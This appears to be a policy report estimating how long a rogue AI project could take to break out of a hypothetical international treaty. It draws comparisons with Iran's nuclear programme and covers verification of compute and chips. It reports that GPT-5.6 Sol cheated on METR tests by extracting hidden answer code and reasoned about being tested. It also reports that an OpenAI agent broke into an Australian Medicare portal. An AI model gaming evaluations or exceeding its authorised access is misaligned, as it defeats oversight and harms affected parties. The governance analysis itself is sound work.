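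Models that perform about equally well can already differ greatly in training compute. In Epoch AI's table of models, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than seven months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 is above the European and Californian compute thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is below both.

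### What a limit on training compute leaves out

Post-training creates a loophole in any limit on the size of a single training run. A regulator can count post-training toward a new model's total, but a rogue team can download a model that someone else trained and use compute only to improve it. The team might then stay far below the limit, no matter how capable the resulting model is.

Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training by spending more compute when people use it. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model. A limit on training compute doesn't restrict this use, but a cap on chips does, because running a model also takes chips.

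The third gap is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model's compute count omits the compute used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress because this extra compute might distort it.

Distillation resembles feeding a centrifuge plant with uranium that another plant has already enriched. Inspectors who counted only the second plant's work would greatly underestimate how close its owner was to a bomb, which is why the 2015 deal capped both Iran's stockpile and its centrifuges. A comparable AI agreement would restrict access to strong models as well as new training. Even if governments deleted the strong models, developers would keep any smaller models they had already distilled.

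### The starting point after deletion

A breakout estimate has to start from the best AI that a rogue team could obtain. If governments destroyed the strongest private models, that would be the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated how far open models trail the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the best open model available and the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than that model. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score, rather than just a plausible chance of being as good.

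The lag also depends on the ability in question. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. It also reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, puts the gap on Epoch AI's general index at roughly three to seven months since early 2025. It adds that models in such comparisons run in simple test software, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

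Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise for the public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models. If the private frontier is further ahead than it looks, deleting the strongest models would set a rogue team back by more than four months; otherwise, deletion would gain very little. The breakout proposal's estimate of 18–32 months after deletion is based on a lag of six to eight months. With a four-month lag, the estimate would fall to 16–28 months.

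Open models can also do real harm already. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. No agreement could take that ability away from people who have downloaded the model, so the level of capability from which a breakout would start can only rise.

### Time horizons as a measure of speed

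METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by the difficulty of the tasks models can complete. It tests each model on about 230 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

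In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. From 2019 onward, the horizon had doubled every 196 days. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates also depend on the tasks used. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024 were 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks shortened both by about a fifth.

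Long tasks matter most for judging dangerous AI, and the evidence on them is the weakest. METR had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, that was still the latest update on 6 October, by which time OpenAI had released the much more capable GPT-6 Astra.

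Results near the top of the range depend heavily on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) examined the twelve-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut it to just over seven hours. The horizon also fell, to nine hours, when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, even though this credited the model with more successes than it really had. This happens because METR fits a single curve to all the results, and a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and stretch its far end. A researcher who helped devise the measure wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

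Errors of this size are less serious than they look, as long as horizons keep doubling quickly. If they double every 89 days, the difference between seven and twelve hours is about two months of progress. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would shift a forecast by three months, which a planner aiming for two or three years of warning could tolerate.

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to allow for. In June, METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.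 METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

A simple breakout estimate shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when its 50% horizon reaches a month of skilled human work, about 167 hours, and that a rogue team would advance as fast as the whole industry has. The table gives the remaining time for Sol under these assumptions.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
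|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 11 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Already past | Already past | Already past |

The choice of doubling time alone changes the estimate by a factor of just over two, much as the assumptions about centrifuges did for Iran. The breakout proposal allows for estimates that are three times too long, so its margin would cover this difference, but not the dispute about cheating, which puts the same model either 11 months from the end point or already past it.

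Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can work the answer out. But a model that finds and exploits flaws in a test has shown some skill that a person could misuse. METR also saw Sol reason about being in a test. Future models may behave differently when they are tested, whereas a uranium sample has the same enrichment whether or not an inspector is measuring it.

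### Scores that depend on the test software

The software that runs a test can change a score as much as a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard test software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It got the higher score with software that also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Testing with the second setup also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

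The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second version, even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard software. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which the outlet had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had taken the test with the standard software. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much better Sol did with the same kind of changes and no new training.

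A treaty that banned models scoring above 80% on this benchmark would therefore permit or forbid Astra depending on which software the inspectors used. The standard software is better for ranking models from different companies because it treats them alike. But inspectors would need the higher score for a breakout estimate, because a rogue team would use whatever software worked best. Even the higher score could underestimate a model if someone later found better settings, so an estimate would have to allow for improvements that need no training.

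### Better centrifuges and better algorithms

The closest nuclear parallel to better algorithms is better centrifuges, since both let the same number of machines do more. Iran's IR-2m does about four times as much enrichment a year as its IR-1. AI developers would get a fourfold gain from algorithms in about 15 months if algorithms improved threefold a year, nine months at sixfold or six months at sixteenfold. They would also get it much more easily, because a developer can copy a better algorithm to every chip it owns, while Iran had to manufacture its better centrifuges and install them in halls where inspectors could count them. Negotiators limited centrifuge research by restricting tests that inspectors could see, and inspectors enforcing a ban on AI research would have fewer such tests to watch.

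### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Uranium enrichment and AI research can both speed up near the end. But enriched uranium doesn't improve the centrifuges, whereas a stronger model may help researchers build the next one. Even a small feedback effect could greatly shorten the warning time. Suppose that ten equal steps separate permitted AI from dangerous AI and that the first step takes four months. At a steady pace, the total is 40 months. If each step takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to about 26 months, and if each takes 20% less, to about 18. In the last case, the final three steps take about two months, compared with 12 at a steady pace. Nobody knows the true percentage, and it might change as models improve.

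AI companies have published some evidence about the distance to dangerous AI. By June 2026, Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages.

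Neither percentage measures speed. Suppose Claude's 26% share used to take 26% of research time. Even if Claude did that part instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ (1 − 0.26)), unless AI also sped up the rest. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The limit would ease if models took over the reviewing too.

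Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because AI can do a growing share of the work and speed it up while progress still depends on people and on adding chips. In June, Anthropic described three possible futures, as The Decoder reported. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes research far more productive but people continue to direct it. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people. The company placed itself on the second path.

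A breakout estimate depends more on how the loop is changing than on its present state. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even if measured on a company's own scale, gives little reason to assume research will stay at its current speed for three years. But it is also weak evidence that the loop will soon run by itself, because the tasks Claude took over first were probably the easiest to hand over.

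Outside observers would have trouble noticing a sudden speedup in AI progress. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, while the IAEA usually keeps its false-alarm rate to 5% or less. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

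Applied to real data, the method showed that progress had almost doubled in speed from about April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models. The method can detect a change of speed but not its cause, so an acceleration need not mean that AI has started to improve itself. It also depends on published scores, which a secret project would not supply.

### Where dangerous AI begins

Experts disagree about how much uranium a bomb requires, but this does little to undermine the calculation of breakout time. Cochran would cut the IAEA's figure to about an eighth, and anyone who agrees with him can use the smaller number in the same formula. Proposals for AI, however, differ on what kind of thing to measure.

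| End point | Who uses it | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched form | The IAEA | Inspectors weigh and sample the material |
| Help with a biological attack | The breakout proposal | Tests of how much a model helps people who lack the skills |
| AI research without human researchers | The breakout proposal; METR assesses models for a similar ability | Time horizons, benchmark scores and expert judgement |
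| Superintelligence | Scher and colleagues | No test exists; they limit training compute instead |

These end points could be years apart. OpenAI decided in July 2025 that it could not rule out that ChatGPT agent would help a novice to cause severe biological harm. If that is enough to make a model dangerous, the breakout time is already zero, and no limit on future training would lengthen it. The breakout proposal gives a guess of one to two years until AI research can proceed without people. Superintelligence might follow quickly or take decades, and a government that feared only superintelligence would see no reason to delete today's models.

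Assessors have so far judged the second of these end points partly by elimination. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, despite having no reliable time horizon for the model. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. This reasoning is sensible for a model released on schedule by a known company, but it would not work for a secret project meant to get ahead of the trend.

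Governments could settle the matter by convention, as the IAEA did when it adopted 25 kg. An agreement might define dangerous AI as any system that completes a stated set of tasks under stated conditions, even if experts doubted that the line was in exactly the right place. But the IAEA has used the same figure for decades, while most AI benchmarks become too easy to be useful within months or years, as Ho and colleagues note. Developers can also train for a known test, and an accused government would find it hard to accept a secret one. The parties would have to update the definition regularly, and each time they would have to decide again which models they may keep.

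## Whether a breach could be detected and answered in time

A warning about AI would help only if governments could act on it before a rogue team reached dangerous AI. A time budget adds up how long it would take to detect a breach, establish that it occurred and respond, then compares the total with the breakout time.

### The time budget for Iran

If Iran had begun enriching uranium to weapons grade at Natanz in 2016, soon after the nuclear deal took effect, inspectors would probably have noticed within a day or two because they could enter the plant every day. The next regular meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors might have been three months away. The old UN sanctions would have returned 30 days after a party to the deal gave notice of a serious breach. The table compares this case with the same breakout in May 2025.

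| Step | Under the 2015 limits | In May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 12 months officially; 7 to 8 according to Albright and Burkhard | Under a week |
| Detection at a declared plant | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Finding at the next regular Board meeting | Up to 3 months | Up to 3 months |
| Return of UN sanctions | 30 days | 30 days |
| Time left for sanctions and diplomacy to work | About 8 months, or 3 to 4 | None |

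The 2015 limits left a useful amount of time even by Albright and Burkhard's shorter estimate. The parties could also have saved up to three months by giving notice immediately, since the deal did not require them to wait for the Board.

The rules allowed governments to act much faster than they did. The Board referred Iran twice, once more than four months after its finding and once almost 15 months after, and the European parties waited six years before giving notice. Governments would presumably have moved faster if Iran had made a dash for a bomb, but by May 2025 only military force would have been quick enough to stop one.

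How long it would take to detect a secret plant is unknown. The Iran nuclear deal allowed at most 24 days to settle a dispute over access, but the 24 days began only when inspectors asked to see a particular site. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such safeguards, without the International Atomic Energy Agency noticing. The Agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, even though some of the work had taken place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

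The additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, was a response to that failure. Baker found no major failure under the stronger rules, but few states have tested them. He also concludes that the Agency learns of suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services. Inspectors have therefore been reliable at the sites they knew about but have depended on others to find the rest.

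### What inspectors can see of a large training run

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them, a lot of electricity and a skilled staff, and it leaves purchase records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that someone has hidden. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

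Monitoring known data centres looks the most promising, because inspectors can attach meters to them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether electricity use can reveal a training run that the operator is trying to disguise. The method checks the readings continuously and catches most disguised runs within a day. The strongest disguise in the study still went undetected for a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computing power to train an equally good model. With that disguise, a 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take about 56 days, giving inspectors more time to find it by other means.

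Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared chips are where their owners say they are. Baker suggests choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips, and gives a formula for how many to check:

n = F · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of chips examined in a year, p the desired probability of detection, M the number of chips a violation needs, N the total number of chips, and F how many times a year inspectors repeat the check. Baker assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. He considers that burden, relative to the size of the world economy, roughly comparable to that of nuclear inspections.

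There are far fewer chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million. If a violation needs 10,000 chips, the formula gives about 4,650 checks a year. But a violation might take only a month, so inspectors would have to repeat the sample every month, which raises the total to about 56,000 checks a year. That is still manageable, but the method works only for declared chips.

### Finding hidden data centres

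Satellite images are the main way to find a data centre without its owner's help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Analysts recognise such sites mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller data centres look much like ordinary commercial buildings, and their electricity use is hard to distinguish from that of other customers.

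This limit rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the treaty's threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, the site would need almost ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale in California's law, but only about three days to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a high limit than a low one. The drawback of Scher and colleagues' cautious limit is that a violation fits into a building that outsiders may not recognise. Better algorithms would create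 the same problem for any limit over time.

Sales records help show how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could account for many of the rest, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, since the large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total.

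Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may be able to spread a training run over several data centres, so it may be hard to exempt sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says of its own satellite work that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. States might also put chips in unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect a data centre there.

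### Where AI is harder to inspect than uranium, and where it is easier

Baker finds no obvious equivalent in AI of the uranium dust that inspectors sample. Chips emit no radiation and look the same after running a forbidden job. Private companies around the world already own millions of them, so enforcing an agreement would start with locating a large existing stock. The IAEA faced a smaller version of this problem when it began inspecting a country's nuclear programme late, as in North Korea, where inspectors found that the state had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

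Trained models are even harder to account for. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium. The thief also needs no training run, so monitoring chips would not reveal the theft. Protecting weights from a foreign state would require a level of security "never seen before", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

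New chips are easier to track than new uranium because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could not currently build a secret factory for them. If inspectors followed every new chip to a monitored site, any hidden stock could only shrink as its chips aged or failed. Detection would therefore be hardest on the day an agreement took effect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside them, one to read the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. Two more get information from people, through whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, and the last is national intelligence work.

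The layers that rely on people could begin soonest because whistleblowing needs no new technology, but they would be less reliable if staff were loyal to a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They describe a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or tested. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and its optimism is about what states could eventually achieve.

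Governments may also fear that inspections would expose their secrets. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country simply put a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Baker thinks similar arrangements could make AI inspections acceptable, but only after engineers develop ways to check chips without revealing the models on them. He advises starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will, as they did with nuclear safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

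### How long one developer took to report an incident

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives some evidence of how soon outsiders would hear about a problem if they relied on the developer to tell them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June, American time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

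| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

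OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through billions of agent runs, then took about another month to email the agency. The message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", counting 84 days from the American date. OpenAI's reporting rules set a slower publication schedule for cases that affect outsiders, partly for security reasons.

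The Medicare case shows that a company can fail to notice its own system's actions for weeks even when it has all the records. An agreement that relied on voluntary reports would face similar delays, even if no developer tried to hide anything. The case did not involve a secret training run, however, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A developer is also more likely to notice that someone is using thousands of its chips than that one agent among many has misbehaved. And in the Hugging Face attack of July, OpenAI identified its own agents within a week of the attack's end.

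### Who could make a finding now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order measures to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission may learn of a run during training. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the Commission has no power to halt training in California or Beijing.

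American commitments depend on the companies' willingness to keep them. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside experts work within the company as embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could learn of a dangerous result long before a foreign inspector, but the companies can send them away because admitting them is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

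The US–China dialogue on AI includes the two governments that matter most, but nothing in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reported plans for it would let either country inspect the other or declare it in breach. In September the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks, set up a channel for reporting incidents and meet again in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 10 November, Bessent said each side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and he expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, was meant to take the dialogue further, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

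Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. If the Medicare agent had entered a Chinese portal instead, the US government could not have used a hotline to warn China until OpenAI reported the incident to it.

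An AI agreement would need a new body or a large extension of an existing one. The IAEA's Board could at least vote on whether Iran had broken its obligations, even if the process was slow and political.

### What governments could do after a finding

An agreed halt would be the fastest response if the chips were already in monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten would start with inspectors, cameras and meters, and shut down a whole site only as a last resort. An operator can cut the power to a building from one point, so a shutdown might take minutes, but the government that controls the building must allow it. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of a tool that can both monitor and disable chips. That safeguard would slow the response, especially if one of those parties were the accused state.

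A chip cut-off would need less cooperation from the accused state. Supplier countries could stop deliveries, and cloud companies could end the state's access to rented chips almost at once. But the state would keep the chips it already owned, and 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A cut-off would work better against a project that still had to add or replace machines. In this respect, a cut-off is closer to export controls on centrifuge parts than to the closure of an enrichment plant.

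Sabotage needs no consent, so it appeals to a government that thinks the other responses will be too slow. The table lists the available figures for an AI time budget, most of which come from a single case or from Iran.

| Entry | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI breakout time | At least 1 year, if governments aim for 3 and are wrong by no more than a factor of three | Guess |
| Detection at a metered data centre | About a day for most disguised runs | Evidence from one study |
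| Detection of a hidden data centre | Mostly possible above 10,000 H100s without concealment; time unknown | Evidence on size, none on speed |
| Notice from the developer | 84 days | Evidence from one incident that did not involve training |
| Finding by a developer about its own model | 25 days | Evidence from OpenAI's rating of Astra |
| Finding by an international body | 4 to 15 months | Analogy with the IAEA's referrals of Iran |
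| Shutdown of a monitored site | About a day | Guess that assumes cooperation |
| Return of agreed sanctions | 30 days | Analogy with the Iran deal |

In the best case, with meters in place and a cooperative developer, detecting and answering a breach would take about 27 days. It would take about eight months if inspectors had to wait 84 days for notice, an international body then acted as quickly as the IAEA's Board did in its first Iranian case, and sanctions took another 30 days. If the body took as long as the Board did in its second referral, the total would be almost 19 months.

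An eight-month process would leave about four months of a one-year breakout time for the sanctions to have an effect. If the target were two years and the same threefold error applied, no time would remain. The slow process would fail in both cases. These figures probably understate the international body's delay, because they count the IAEA's delays only from its finding to its referral. The choice of institution therefore matters as much as the quality of the sensors, since power meters that raise an alarm in a day would be of little use if governments then argued for more than a year.

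### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished rather than wait for a treaty body to act. They would see the project as a threat whether it succeeded or failed, because a state that kept control of the system could dominate them, and losing control would endanger everyone. According to the paper, a state that expected this sabotage would have little reason to try.

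"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Like the Israeli and American strikes on Iran, it relies on attacking precursors, in this case data centres, chips and training runs. A state would first spy on the project, then interfere with it secretly, then openly attack its computers or power supply, then bomb data centres, and finally turn to wider hostilities.

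Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this deterrence already exists between the leading AI powers. An owner could try to protect a data centre by burying it, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They add that, to maintain deterrence, states should explain in advance how they would escalate and should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

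Critics object that rivals cannot see how close a project is to success. A satellite can show a building and its cooling plant, but not what the chips inside are doing. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's report that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". Judging a model's ability is even harder, as METR's conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less than METR did. A rival might attack an ordinary commercial project, or overlook a dangerous one because a better algorithm let the developer use fewer chips.

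Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a project meant to secure a monopoly would be very large and therefore easy to see from space. They also think most AI companies would be easy to spy on. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. In time, AI systems might inspect code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing secrets, though they call this idea speculative.

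The reply is convincing that rivals could detect a huge project, but much less convincing that they could track its progress. Several companies already run very large data centres for ordinary customers, so size alone would not show which one rivals should fear. Inspections could provide the missing information, but a treaty would need the same inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium partly because no one could verify it, yet their own scheme becomes safer only as that problem is solved. Iran also counts against their claim that threats lead to inspections, since inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium after the bombing. The United States and China might behave differently, because each could retaliate in kind and would have more reason to reassure the other.

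Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to disguise sabotage. But a developer that blames a software fault has not learned that its rivals will stop it, and will probably try again. The saboteur may not know whether the attack worked. Open attacks make the threat clearer but carry a much higher risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so.

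Sabotage would also have to come early. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can keep copies of the weights in several places, and bombing the data centre that trained it would not destroy them. Iran's 60% enriched uranium similarly apparently outlasted the plants that enriched it, although uranium, unlike model weights, can't be copied.
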